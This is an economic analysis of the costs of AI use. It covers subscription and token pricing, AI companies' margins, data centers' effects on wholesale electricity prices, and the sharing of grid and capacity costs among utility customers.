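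A company can also reduce the cost of each prompt. When subscribers reached the limit of 160 messages, OpenAI switched their chats to a smaller model until the limit reset. It made a similar change when it lifted the cap on free chats, making Luna the free model, Engadget reported in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. Luna's tokens cost about a fortieth to a fiftieth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and unlimited use of a much cheaper model may well waste less than limited use of an expensive one.

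AI companies design all of these measures around their own costs and capacity. They have good reason to stop a task that costs them $1 and is worth 20 cents to a subscriber, but much less reason to consider the smoke from a power plant unless somebody makes them pay for it.

### Whether users respond to information or price

Many people could probably use less powerful AI without losing much. Zhang and Long had 10,000 public chatbot conversations sorted by the least powerful tool that seemed good enough. In 6.4 percent, the user needed only something like a search engine or a calculator, not a language model. A small model seemed sufficient for another 35.4 percent, and only 5.3 percent appeared to need a strong reasoning model.

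Zhang and Long calculate that choosing the right tool for each task would save about 10 percent of the energy if a standard large model would otherwise handle everything, and about 76 percent if a reasoning model would. The second case is extreme, since most services don't use heavy reasoning for every question. Their sorting of tasks is also preliminary. Nobody has yet checked whether the smaller models' answers would have satisfied users, and no energy is saved when someone has to redo a bad answer.

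Zhang and Long also tested whether information changes which tools people choose. Participants picked a tool for common tasks such as checking the weather, rewriting a sentence and debugging code, then saw the type of task, a recommended level of AI and a rough comparison of energy and cost. Zhang and Long write in their draft that participants moved toward less powerful tools for simple tasks, but they don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and their conclusion refers to "expected empirical results."

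Even a large effect would be hard to interpret, because the participants received a recommendation together with the energy figures and may have followed the advice. Zhang and Long propose a further experiment to separate the two influences. It would compare a label showing energy and cost, a recommendation, and a default setting that the user can override. Until someone runs it, there is little basis for claiming that telling users about energy will reduce their use.

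Evidence on how price affects use is mostly indirect. Customers who ran coding agents all day on a flat fee would presumably have run them less if the work had cost them thousands of dollars. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable 5 had been hard to manage while subscriptions included it, but the model was new and unusually capable, so price can't explain all of that demand. Anthropic has not published how much Pro subscribers reduced their use once they had to pay. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) simply assumes in its model of computing prices that a 1 percent higher price cuts use by about 1 percent.

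### Whether AI companies sell below cost

Critics often cite AI companies' losses as proof that users don't cover the cost of their use. OpenAI's losses are large. In 2025 it spent $34 billion, according to audited accounts obtained by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*), and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot (*OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*).

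Most of that spending went to things other than answering users, such as research and training new models. If Quiggin's figure of about $8 billion for running the services is right, revenue exceeded the running cost by about $5 billion, even with free users included, and the loss came from the other spending. OpenAI expects to keep spending more than it earns. In July 2026 it projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

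Anthropic's accounts are more recent and more detailed, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. In 2024 it spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to the investor Tunguz. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company had $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. Since that spending includes training, customers as a group were paying much more than the computing that served them cost.

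Outside analysts disagree about the size of the margin on serving customers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter, while estimates described by the economist DeLong put its margin on running models above 70 percent. Based on the accounts, the margin was probably higher than PitchBook's estimate. A 44 percent margin would mean that serving customers took 56 percent of revenue, but all computing, including training, took 48 percent that quarter. Serving customers would therefore need to have large costs other than computing.

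Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $2 billion of its costs were non-cash spending on a donation-matching program, unrelated to serving users. The $5 billion it spent on short-term computing is more relevant, because this capacity was more expensive than usual, according to Sacra, a research firm.

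When a company has to rent expensive capacity to keep up with demand, each additional use costs it more than the average use. Based on the figures in 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's accounts, the company's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and its spending on computing grew by about $4.3 billion. Each additional dollar of revenue came with about 79 cents of additional spending on computing, compared with an average of 48 cents in the second quarter. Training accounts for an unknown part of the additional spending, so the cost of serving the extra use was probably lower.

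Marginal cost can also fall far below the average. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand falls short, many of its chips will be idle, and serving one more prompt will cost little beyond electricity. In Pyltsov and Zeng's small simulation, which uses an older open model, electricity costs less than 1 cent per million tokens when chips are plentiful. Companies charge 20 cents to $3 per million tokens for the same model, and their prices generally stay the same all day.

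Customers who pay per token generally cover the running cost, and at quiet times they pay many times the short-run marginal cost. The high price deters some low-value but worthwhile use, which is a real loss. But it also helps pay for the chips, and a price equal to the cost of electricity would not. Companies sell below marginal cost mainly when use is free or flat-rate.

### Why investors' losses are not an external cost

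When an AI company sells below cost, its investors pay the difference. They chose to invest, and they own a share of any later profit. Because they are part of the transaction, their loss is not an external cost.

A low price still affects outsiders because it increases use. Suppose each of the subscriber's tasks also causes 10 cents of harm through pollution. At a price of $1, she runs three tasks and causes other people 30 cents of harm. If investors cover the cost and she pays nothing per task, she runs five and the harm rises to 50 cents. Including the pollution raises the total waste on the last two tasks from $1.20 to $1.40, and investors bear none of the extra 20 cents.

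Ending the subsidy would remove those 20 cents of harm but leave the other 30 cents unpaid. An AI company can therefore leave an external cost whether it profits on every prompt or loses billions, and it may leave none if its electricity is clean.

### When free use makes sense

Advertisers sometimes pay for prompts that are free to users. OpenAI, for example, shows advertisements to free users in some countries. Suppose advertisers pay $1 per thousand prompts. A thousand short prompts cost about 56 cents at Luna's list price, so the company would earn 44 cents more than that. If the advertisements are worth what advertisers pay for them, even prompts that users barely value can be worth running.

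Free users may also provide training data in exchange for the service. Anthropic can train models on conversations from its individual plans unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those from its business plans. Some free users later become paying customers, so free use also serves as marketing. Billing everyone a twentieth of a cent per prompt would probably cost more than it brought in.

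None of this pays for pollution, but in the example, a thousand short chat prompts use only about 3 cents' worth of electricity. The pollution would have to cause about 15 times that much harm to cancel the gain of 44 cents. The argument is much weaker for agents, because few advertisers would pay $1 to appear beside a single coding task. Anthropic's free plan does not include its coding agent.

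## How data centers change wholesale electricity prices

Wholesale markets set the initial price of electricity in much of the United States. A large data center, which needs electricity every hour, can raise that price for every other buyer in the area. This effect is a pecuniary externality, which is wasteful only under certain conditions.

### How the market sets a price

In a wholesale market, the owner of each power plant states the lowest price it will accept for electricity in each hour. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand, accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough electricity. The last offer it accepts sets the price for every plant it uses. NYISO's *Locational Based Marginal Pricing*, a guide from New York's grid operator, illustrates this with four plants, the fourth of which sets the price. If the fourth plant offers $40 per megawatt-hour, a plant that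 offered $20 also receives $40, and the extra $20 helps pay for building it.

How much new demand raises the wholesale price depends on the running cost of the next plant needed to meet it. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that American coal plants cost an average of $31 per megawatt-hour to run in 2025, gas plants $47 and oil plants $356. Gas plants ranged from $14 to $558. Another gigawatt of demand may require a gas plant that costs a dollar more per megawatt-hour than the last one on a mild night, or hundreds of dollars more on a very hot evening. Every buyer then pays that plant's price.

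Prices also differ from place to place. The locational marginal price is the cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour to a particular point on the grid, and it has three components:

- **Energy** is the cost of producing another megawatt-hour if the lines had unlimited room. It is the same everywhere on the grid.
- **Losses** are the cost of the electricity that turns into heat on the way.
- **Congestion** is the cost of working around a full line. When a line reaches its limit, the operator has to run a more expensive plant on the far side, as Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* explains.

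If the energy component is $35, losses add $2 and a full transmission line adds $23, a data center at that location pays $60. The loss and congestion components can be negative where extra demand shortens the distance power travels or relieves a full line.

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. According to its rulebook, a buyer in its spot market pays "the full marginal cost of delivering an increment of energy" to its location (PJM 2020). If that is right, a data center that buys at this price covers the short-run marginal cost of its electricity, except for the cost of any pollution that power plant owners don't pay for.

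When a line is full and no plant can relieve it, PJM lets the flow exceed the line's limit and uses a penalty price, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, to calculate the locational price. This is a form of shortage pricing, but PJM often triggers it by lowering a line's limit in its software, typically by 5 percent. The market's independent monitor considers about 94 percent of those uses incorrect (Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026)). If the monitor is right, data centers and everyone else sometimes pay more than the marginal cost.

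These penalties accounted for 45 percent of the rise in PJM's average energy price, from $51.75 in the first half of 2025 to $72.54 in the first half of 2026. Fuel and related supplies accounted for another 35 percent. Flows exceeded limits most often on 500-kilovolt lines, mainly during a severe winter storm, but flows on lines in Virginia's data center district also exceeded limits for several hours in May. Total electricity use from January to July was only 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, so the rise in the price is a poor measure of data centers' effect on it. The monitor's estimate of data centers' cost doesn't measure that effect either, because it covers only capacity payments (Utility Dive, 2026).

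### What happens to the money

Suppose buyers in a region use 20 gigawatts in a given hour at a price of $40. A data center then opens and uses 1 gigawatt more. The grid operator has to call on more plants, with running costs that rise steadily from $40 for the first to $44 for the last, and the price for everyone becomes $44.

| In one hour | Change |
|---|---|
| Payments by existing buyers (20,000 megawatt-hours at $4 more) | +$80,000 |
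| Payments by the data center (1,000 megawatt-hours at $44) | +$44,000 |
| Plants' running costs (1,000 megawatt-hours at an average of $42) | +$42,000 |
| Plants' profits | +$82,000 |

The existing buyers pay $80,000 more for the same electricity. All of that money goes to plants that were already running and whose costs have not changed, so it is a transfer. The data center pays $44,000, which covers the $42,000 cost of running the additional plants and leaves their owners $2,000.

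The region's buyers together now spend $124,000 more per hour, nearly three times what the data center pays. The data center still pays for all the extra fuel and other running costs, which come to only $42,000 per hour. Charging it the full $124,000 would keep out users who value the electricity at far more than it costs to produce.

If every hour of the year were like this one, the transfer would cost existing buyers about $700 million a year, compared with the data center's own bill of $385 million. But many buyers have fixed-price contracts and notice the increase only when they renew.

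### The effect so far

Kay and colleagues estimated how much data centers change wholesale prices by modeling the power system with and without them. Their model includes 3,368 coal, gas and oil units in the 48 contiguous states. For each hour from January 2021 to September 2025, it finds the cheapest combination of available units that can meet the demand left over after nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric power. They then subtracted the data centers' estimated demand and ran the model again. The estimated effect on the price is the difference between the two results in the operating cost of the last unit needed to meet demand.

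The weak point of the analysis is its estimate of data centers' demand. No operator publishes how much power its data centers draw each hour, and a third of the sites in the researchers' database have no reported capacity. Kay and colleagues therefore use four scenarios. In the highest, every data center runs constantly at full power. The two middle scenarios use the industry's reported averages, and the lowest halves them.

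The paper concludes that data centers have raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By late 2025 the increase was between 50 cents and $2 per megawatt-hour, or at most 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the region covering most of Virginia and the Carolinas, it was about $5 per megawatt-hour in the middle scenarios, more than 10 percent of the price. In Texas it was less than $1, even though the state has the second-largest concentration of data centers, probably because developers there have built so many new power plants.

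The model estimates that data centers added $6.2 billion to the payments these plants received in the first nine months of 2025, in the scenario where data centers run mainly in business hours. Of that, $4.0 billion covered extra running costs and $2.1 billion, or 35 percent, was additional profit. Since 2021, the plants have received an extra $34.4 billion, of which $12.6 billion, or 37 percent, was profit. Profit was a larger share in the example above, two-thirds of the extra payments, because the price rose by 10 percent, much more than the national average.

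Kay and colleagues describe the $12.6 billion as a transfer from wholesale buyers to suppliers. This figure understates the transfer because the model leaves out the gains of nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants, which also receive the higher market price. But $7.0 billion of the $12.6 billion arose in regions where utilities own the plants and regulators base rates on their costs, and Kay and colleagues expect that money to return to customers eventually. Plant owners could keep the remaining $5.6 billion, which arose in regions with wholesale markets.

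The price estimates could be wrong in either direction. The model leaves out start-up costs and congestion within regions, so its hourly prices vary much less than real ones, with a standard deviation of $19 rather than $87. The model therefore misses many of the hours in which extra demand is most expensive. But it assumes that the country would have had the same power plants without data centers. Owners would probably have built fewer plants or closed more old ones, and prices without data centers would then have been higher than in the model.

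The range for 2028 is much wider. If companies built every announced data center and ran it at full power all the time, wholesale prices would be about 50 percent higher than without data centers. This scenario is very unlikely, and in many hours the modeled system doesn't have enough power to supply the data centers. In the central scenarios, which leave out 40 percent of the planned capacity and use ordinary running hours, prices rise by about 20 percent. Kay and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these outcomes. Slower construction of wind and solar plants would raise prices further in all of them.

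Location strongly affects these results. If companies had placed their computing wherever electricity was cheapest to generate, and lines could carry power anywhere, Texas would have had about 49 percent of it in 2024 and 2025 instead of 12 percent. Virginia and the Carolinas would have had less than 1 percent instead of 39 percent. This isn't a realistic plan, because companies also need fiber-optic cables, skilled workers and short distances to users, but the difference suggests that electricity prices have had little influence on where they build.

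### A scenario for Texas in 2030

Electricity in Texas may not stay cheap. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if companies completed all 371 data center projects they have announced or already opened in the state. By 2030 these data centers would have a capacity of 38.9 gigawatts and run at about 90 percent of it. Other demand on the grid varies between 35 and 85 gigawatts.

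Unlike Kay and colleagues, who held the set of power plants fixed, Zhou and colleagues used a model that adds new plants, batteries and transmission lines at the lowest total cost. With weather like that of 2023, the average May–October wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. That adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of serving a household, and charges for stronger transmission lines add another 0.52 cents, for a total of 1.64 cents, 68 percent of it from wholesale prices.

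| Assumption | Wholesale price | Transmission charge | Total, cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| New gas plants also beside data centers | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Existing sites only, and data centers' demand left out when dividing transmission costs | 1.12 | 0.75 | 1.87 |

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $15 more in the first case and about $8 more in the second. Most of the increase remains even when data centers pay their share of the cost of power lines, because it comes from the market price of electricity.

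The main physical problem is delivering electricity to the data centers. If the state adds only power plants and batteries, at existing gas sites or with wind and solar near the data centers, the investment costs an average of $16.7 billion a year and prices still spike at some points on the grid. Also adding transmission lines reduces the average to $4.5 billion a year. Gas plants beside the data centers have a similar effect because they need less transmission, but if they cost 25 percent more to build than plants elsewhere, the model's plan again includes many more lines.

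A data center can be easy or very hard to supply, depending on where it connects to the grid. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of data center demand in Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the six months, compared with 18,700 gigawatt-hours in Childress, a small town in northwest Texas.

In their main case, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the grid needs $32.4 billion of reinforcement, or about $2.7 billion a year. Data centers would pay roughly $0.8 billion of that, and other customers the rest, under the usual method, which splits the cost according to each customer's share of demand at the summer peaks.

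These results describe a scenario, and Zhou and colleagues write that they are "not forecasts of actual household electricity bills." Developers often announce projects that they never build, and some will generate their own power. About 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts already operate, so part of the modeled increase has already happened. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data. A version of the model that follows Texas's rules for pricing shortages more closely puts the wholesale part alone at 0.81 cents in 2023 weather and at 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the other four years. The model recovers a full year's cost of new plants in six months, so the increase does not apply to the whole year.

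If developers complete only a quarter of the planned capacity, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, well over half of what it is if they complete all of it. This is because once a grid needs new plants, the price has to cover the cost of building them, the *r* in Crampes and Estache's formula *p* = *c* + *r*. That cost is much the same per unit whether developers build ten plants or forty.

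### Why a higher price is not automatically a waste

A third model, by the economists Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, compares the transfer with the loss of output in the rest of the economy. It estimates that if the United States adds about 113 gigawatts of data centers by 2035 and builds no new power plants, electricity generators' profits will rise by about $60 billion a year and fuel suppliers will gain roughly $20 billion. Higher electricity prices will reduce output in other industries by about $20 billion, or 0.07 percent of the economy (HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026)). If developers build enough new plants, the loss of output falls close to zero.

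Even the $20 billion is not necessarily wasted. When a factory uses less electricity because the price has risen from $40 to $44, the power it gives up was worth less than $44 to the factory. If that power is worth more than $44 to the data center, moving it there is a gain.

The argument depends on the assumption that data centers buy electricity only when it is worth the price to somebody. All three models fix the data centers' demand in advance, so they can't be used to test this assumption. It may also be false for some AI use, because people on free or flat-rate plans don't have to weigh the value of a task against its cost. If a data center outbids a factory for power and uses it on tasks worth almost nothing, there is a real loss. The wholesale market passes that loss on, but the price that the AI user faces causes it.

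The transfer can also be unfair without being wasteful, and rebates to poorer households would address the unfairness directly.

### When households cannot borrow or move

Lee and Schmalz use a three-period model to show how limits on borrowing and the cost of moving can make a price increase inefficient. In the second period, a data center arrives and electricity prices rise. In the third, the power companies return all their revenue to households. A household that can borrow freely is no worse off, because it borrows to pay the higher bill, keeps its other spending the same, and repays the loan when the money comes back.

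Now suppose lenders impose a limit,

*d* ≤ *κq*,

where *d* is the loan, *q* is the value of the household's assets, such as its home, and *κ* is the fraction of that value it can borrow. A household at the limit has to cut other spending to pay the bill. When many households do this, asset prices fall, which lowers the limit and forces further cuts.

For example, suppose households can borrow half the value of their homes, and each dollar they cut from spending lowers that value by 50 cents. A $1,000 increase in the bill first causes a $1,000 cut. Home values then fall by $500, the borrowing limit falls by $250, and households have to cut another $250. Each cut is a quarter of the one before, so the total is about $1,333. Households get their money back later, so they don't lose the whole amount. Their loss comes from going without things when they needed them most. No single buyer of electricity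 takes this effect into account.

The timing of the repayment is therefore crucial. If the power companies returned the money immediately, nobody would need a loan and the problem would disappear. A partial rebate is often enough. For example, a household that can pay $240 of a $300 bill without cutting other spending needs only a 20 percent rebate. Lee and Schmalz think Microsoft's promise to pay higher electricity rates for its data centers would help in a similar way, by leaving households with more money while prices are high. The other policy they derive is a tax on household borrowing before prices rise, which would leave people with more room to borrow afterward.

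A household can also avoid the higher price by moving to a place without a data center. If moving is expensive, it must either stay and pay the higher price or move and use up credit it would need for other things. In the model, people leave only when the price increase is large enough to justify the cost of moving.

Lee and Schmalz show that this kind of loss can happen, but they don't estimate its size. Some of their simplifications also matter. They represent the data center as an increase in households' own demand for electricity, and they assume that the supply of power can't grow and that the money eventually returns to the same households. The last assumption resembles a region where regulators set rates by cost, with the delay depending on how quickly regulators pass the savings on. In a market region, the plants' shareholders keep the money, so a household that owns no shares is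 left poorer.

To apply the argument to AI, researchers would have to show that data centers raise bills enough to push many households to their borrowing limits. Kay and colleagues estimate a national increase of at most 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if utilities passed it on in full, this would add less than $2 a month to a typical bill, too little to force many people into debt. The $15 monthly increase in the Texas scenario, however, could do real harm to families already behind on their bills.

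### Market power

A price increase is also inefficient if sellers create it by holding back power. Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of capacity and one company owns 5 of them. When demand is 90 gigawatts, the other companies can meet it on their own. If data centers raise demand to 97, the region needs at least 2 gigawatts from that company, which can then ask for almost any price the rules allow. Holding back power is wasteful because cheap plants sit idle while more expensive ones run or customers go without.

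Proving that data centers help plant owners use market power would require evidence that owners withheld plants or offered power far above its running cost, and that they did so more often because data centers had tightened the market. PJM's energy market shows little sign of this so far. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's markets, judged the energy market's results competitive in 2025 but said the capacity auctions' results were not (MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*). In the first half of 2026, the part of the energy price that the monitor links to market power rose from $5.75 to $7.57 per megawatt-hour, but its share of the price fell from 11 to 10 percent because the total price rose faster. Kay and colleagues assume competition throughout and make no claim about market power.

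### Barriers to new power plants

High prices are supposed to attract new plants, which then bring prices down. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) argues that a lasting increase in demand leads the industry to invest in new equipment, so the running cost of the last plant needed to meet demand can fall again, as long as nothing prevents construction.

Many obstacles currently slow the addition of new power supply. Buyers of new gas turbines wait five to seven years, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). Wind and solar projects are faster to build but often face permitting problems and local opposition. In PJM, forecast demand for the year starting in mid-2028 rose by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centers, while the auction for that year attracted only about half a gigawatt of new resources.

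A delay in building power plants is not necessarily a market failure. If factories can't make turbines any faster, electricity is scarce, and a high price reflects that scarcity. To show that the price is inefficient, critics would have to identify plants that would be worth their full cost and that somebody is blocking.

Owners of existing plants may hold back new supply to keep prices high. Suppose a company owns 5,000 megawatts and considers adding a 100-megawatt plant that would produce power for $35 per megawatt-hour, including the cost of building it. The new supply would lower the market price from $44 to $43. The plant would bring in $4,300 an hour, but the company would lose $5,000 an hour in revenue from its existing plants, so it doesn't build. Buyers would have paid $43 per megawatt-hour for electricity that cost $35 to produce, so a gain of $8 per megawatt-hour is lost.

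Crosier and colleagues find the same effect in a simulation based on Texas, where investment eventually slows even though data centers keep arriving. But they assume that one investor owns every power plant in the market, which makes the incentive to hold back on building as strong as possible. A company with no existing plants would build the one in the example, so the argument works only where something keeps newcomers out, such as long waits to connect to the grid.

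Government policy may also raise prices, but the critics disagree about which policies are to blame. Pirrong argues that climate rules discourage investment in fossil-fuel plants and favor less reliable renewable ones. Crosier and colleagues emphasize the political and permitting obstacles that renewable projects face. Either kind of barrier would make data centers' demand raise prices more for other customers, and removing it would lower prices without any charge on AI. But removing barriers to fossil-fuel plants could also increase pollution, and the lower electricity price would not include the cost of that pollution.

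## Who pays for the new power plants and lines

Wholesale energy prices cover the cost of running power plants and part of the cost of building them. Customers pay for the rest, and for the power lines, in two main ways. Regulated utilities add the cost of new equipment to their rates, and some grid operators, including PJM, hold auctions that set payments to plant owners for keeping their plants available. Either system can leave households paying for equipment that a data center needs.

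### How a utility recovers the cost of a line

A regulated utility asks its state commission for permission to collect a certain amount of revenue each year, usually

*R* = *O* + *D* + *iB*,

where *O* is operating costs and taxes, *D* is the year's depreciation, *B* is the value of the equipment that customers have not yet paid off, and *i* is the rate of return that the commission allows. The utility's profit comes from *iB*, so it grows when the utility builds more, and a large new customer is a good reason to build.

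Totals for the rate increases utilities requested in 2025 vary widely. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) gives a record $31 billion. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's total of $18 billion and reports that regulators approved about two-thirds of what utilities requested.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line for a single data center. If the line lasts 40 years, depreciation is $2.5 million a year. A 7 percent return adds $7 million in the first year and upkeep adds $0.5 million, for a total of $10 million. The return shrinks as customers pay off the line.

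The commission also decides how to divide this cost among classes of customers. Suppose the data center draws a steady 250 megawatts and accounts for 20 percent of the utility's sales but 10 percent of demand in the busiest hour of the year, when households are running their air conditioners. Households account for 40 percent of sales and 55 percent of demand in that hour. Other businesses account for the rest of both.

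| Rule for dividing the $10 million | Households | Other businesses | Data center | Per household, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million | $0.82 |
| Share of peak demand | $5.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.0 million | $1.13 |
| Share of last year's peak, before the data center opened | $6.1 million | $3.9 million | $0 | $1.25 |
| Data center pays for its own line | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $0 |

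The line costs the same whichever rule the commission chooses. In the Texas simulation, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that excluding data centers from sharing transmission costs raised the cost to households without changing what the state had to build. Texas divides these costs according to customers' demand at four peaks, so a data center that switches off at those peaks can avoid much of the charge. This discount is justified if it saves the state from building another line, but if the lines already exist, it mostly moves their cost to other customers. A 2025 state law requires a review of the method.

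Large customers' lower rates per kilowatt-hour are often justified. Many data centers connect directly to high-voltage lines and don't use the local poles and wires, where spending has risen sharply in recent years, according to the Daily Herald. But the Center on Global Energy Policy also blames the lower rates on methods of dividing costs that have long protected big commercial users from paying their share.

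Households may have nobody to argue for a different rule. Ted Kury of the University of Florida points out that state consumer advocates often have to represent all customers impartially. They can argue for keeping a utility's total costs down, but the law may bar them from arguing that data centers should pay more of those costs and households less, while data centers' own representatives face no such restriction.

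### When a data center lowers other customers' rates

Other customers gain whenever a data center pays the utility more than it adds to the utility's costs. Suppose the data center in the example pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $154 million a year, and its energy costs the utility 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has no spare capacity, it also has to build a 250-megawatt gas plant. According to EESI, an environmental policy institute, plants due to open in 2030 or later cost about $2,000 per kilowatt, and that may soon rise to $3,000. In the table, the plant's yearly cost is a tenth of its construction cost, the same assumption as for the line.

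| Millions of dollars a year | Spare capacity | New plant at $2,000 per kilowatt | New plant at $3,000 per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center's payments | 154 | 154 | 154 |
| Energy | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Line | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New plant | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Left over for other customers | +56 | +6 | −19 |

The utility could cut everyone else's rates by about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour if it had spare capacity, but would have to raise them by about 0.2 cents if it needed the most expensive plant. A discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour for the data center would cost $22 million a year and turn the small gain in the middle case into a loss of $16 million.

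Consultants at the Brattle Group found a similar range. They estimate that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6 percent or raise them by up to 9 percent, and that regulators control most of the factors that determine the outcome. Roberts (2026) interviews two of the consultants in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. In North Dakota, which had spare grid capacity and plenty of cheap wind power, prices fell as large customers arrived, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

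In Britain, the regulator sets the total revenue of the network companies for five years at a time, so the network charge per unit falls as more electricity is sold. Boswall estimates in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* that new data centers there would save existing customers about £1.8 billion a year, or £16 for an average household. The saving would be smaller if the data centers needed more new lines than the regulator has already approved.

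### Special contracts

Outsiders usually can't make this calculation when a utility and a data center negotiate a private contract. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe, who wrote the Harvard study of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings, suspect that some of these contracts shift costs to the public. Martin compares them with a deal revealed in a lawsuit against Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas. Duke had offered one of its biggest customers cheap power and planned to recover the discount from customers who had no other supplier. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) puts the subsidy at $325 million.

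The Duke case is good evidence that a utility can have the motive and the means to shift costs in this way, but it gives little indication of how often utilities do so for data centers. Even a contract with published terms can be hard to judge. In the example above, a rate of 6 cents would leave other customers $34 million a year better off if the utility had spare capacity, but $16 million a year worse off if it had to build a plant at $2,000 per kilowatt. A commission has to know what the utility would have built without the data center to determine whether other customers are subsidizing it or benefiting from it.

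### The Cornell estimate

To estimate the overall shift in costs, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University compared electricity demand with grid construction on four major American grids between 2020 and 2025, using records of roughly 4,000 existing and proposed data centers, in a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports their estimate that infrastructure costs linked to data center growth came to $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38 percent. The other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents, and lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

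The researcher You attributes much of the shift to rules that divide costs by past consumption. A data center that hasn't opened yet has no past consumption, so existing customers pay for the equipment it will need. Feng and You found that residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio also help pay for grid upgrades linked to data centers in Virginia.

The 38 percent figure depends heavily on which costs count as linked to data centers. Annual transmission investment on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34 billion in 2025. Data centers drove much of the increase, but utilities were also replacing old lines and preparing for storms. If a new line replaces a worn-out one and also serves a data center, researchers could reasonably attribute to the data center either the line's full cost or only the extra cost of making it larger. The more of the cost they attribute to data centers,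 the smaller the share data centers appear to cover.

Figures for a single year may also exaggerate the shift. Under a rule based on past consumption, a data center starts to pay its share once it has been open for a while, and customers pay for a line over decades. The data centers of 2025, if they open, will therefore probably end up paying more than 38 percent, though they may still pay much less than the full cost. In the example, the data center's share of the line's $10 million annual cost rises from nothing to between $1 million and $2 million.

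An earlier estimate, in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* (Jacobs, 2025), covers only the cost of connecting data centers to the grid. It found that utilities in seven states charged $4.3 billion of these costs to customers in general in 2024. Jacobs works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. By late 2026 data centers were generally paying for their own connections, so this part of the problem may be shrinking. The cost of upgrades deeper in the grid is harder to assign to anyone.

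### PJM's capacity auctions

In most of PJM's region, customers pay for the availability of power plants through a capacity auction. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and buys commitments from power plants to be available. It counts only part of each plant's full output, based on how reliably that type of plant performs when a shortage is most likely. Customers who agree to cut their use in an emergency can sell commitments too. Every seller in an area receives the same price, regardless of its plant's age.

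The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each auction covers a year that starts in June.

| Year covered | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the temporary cap | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
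| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

After the price rose ninefold in one auction, PJM worked with the region's governors and federal regulators to set a price cap and floor for the next four auctions. The price has reached the cap in all three held so far. PJM scheduled the fourth, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026.

The total value differs from what customers pay. PJM (2026) notes that some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts with them, so the auction price doesn't affect what those utilities pay for that supply.

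At the capped price of $325 per megawatt-day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. PJM requires about 0.94 megawatts of counted capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so a data center that draws 500 megawatts would owe about $56 million a year, compared with about $95 million at the simulated price without the cap. The governors wanted to protect households, but the cap also gives data centers a large discount when capacity is scarce.

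The price cap barely reduced supply in the short run. When PJM simulated removing it, payments for 2028/29 rose by $13.3 billion but supply rose by only 77 megawatts, because owners had hardly any more plants to offer. But the simulation assumes that owners would have made the same offers without a cap, and PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment.

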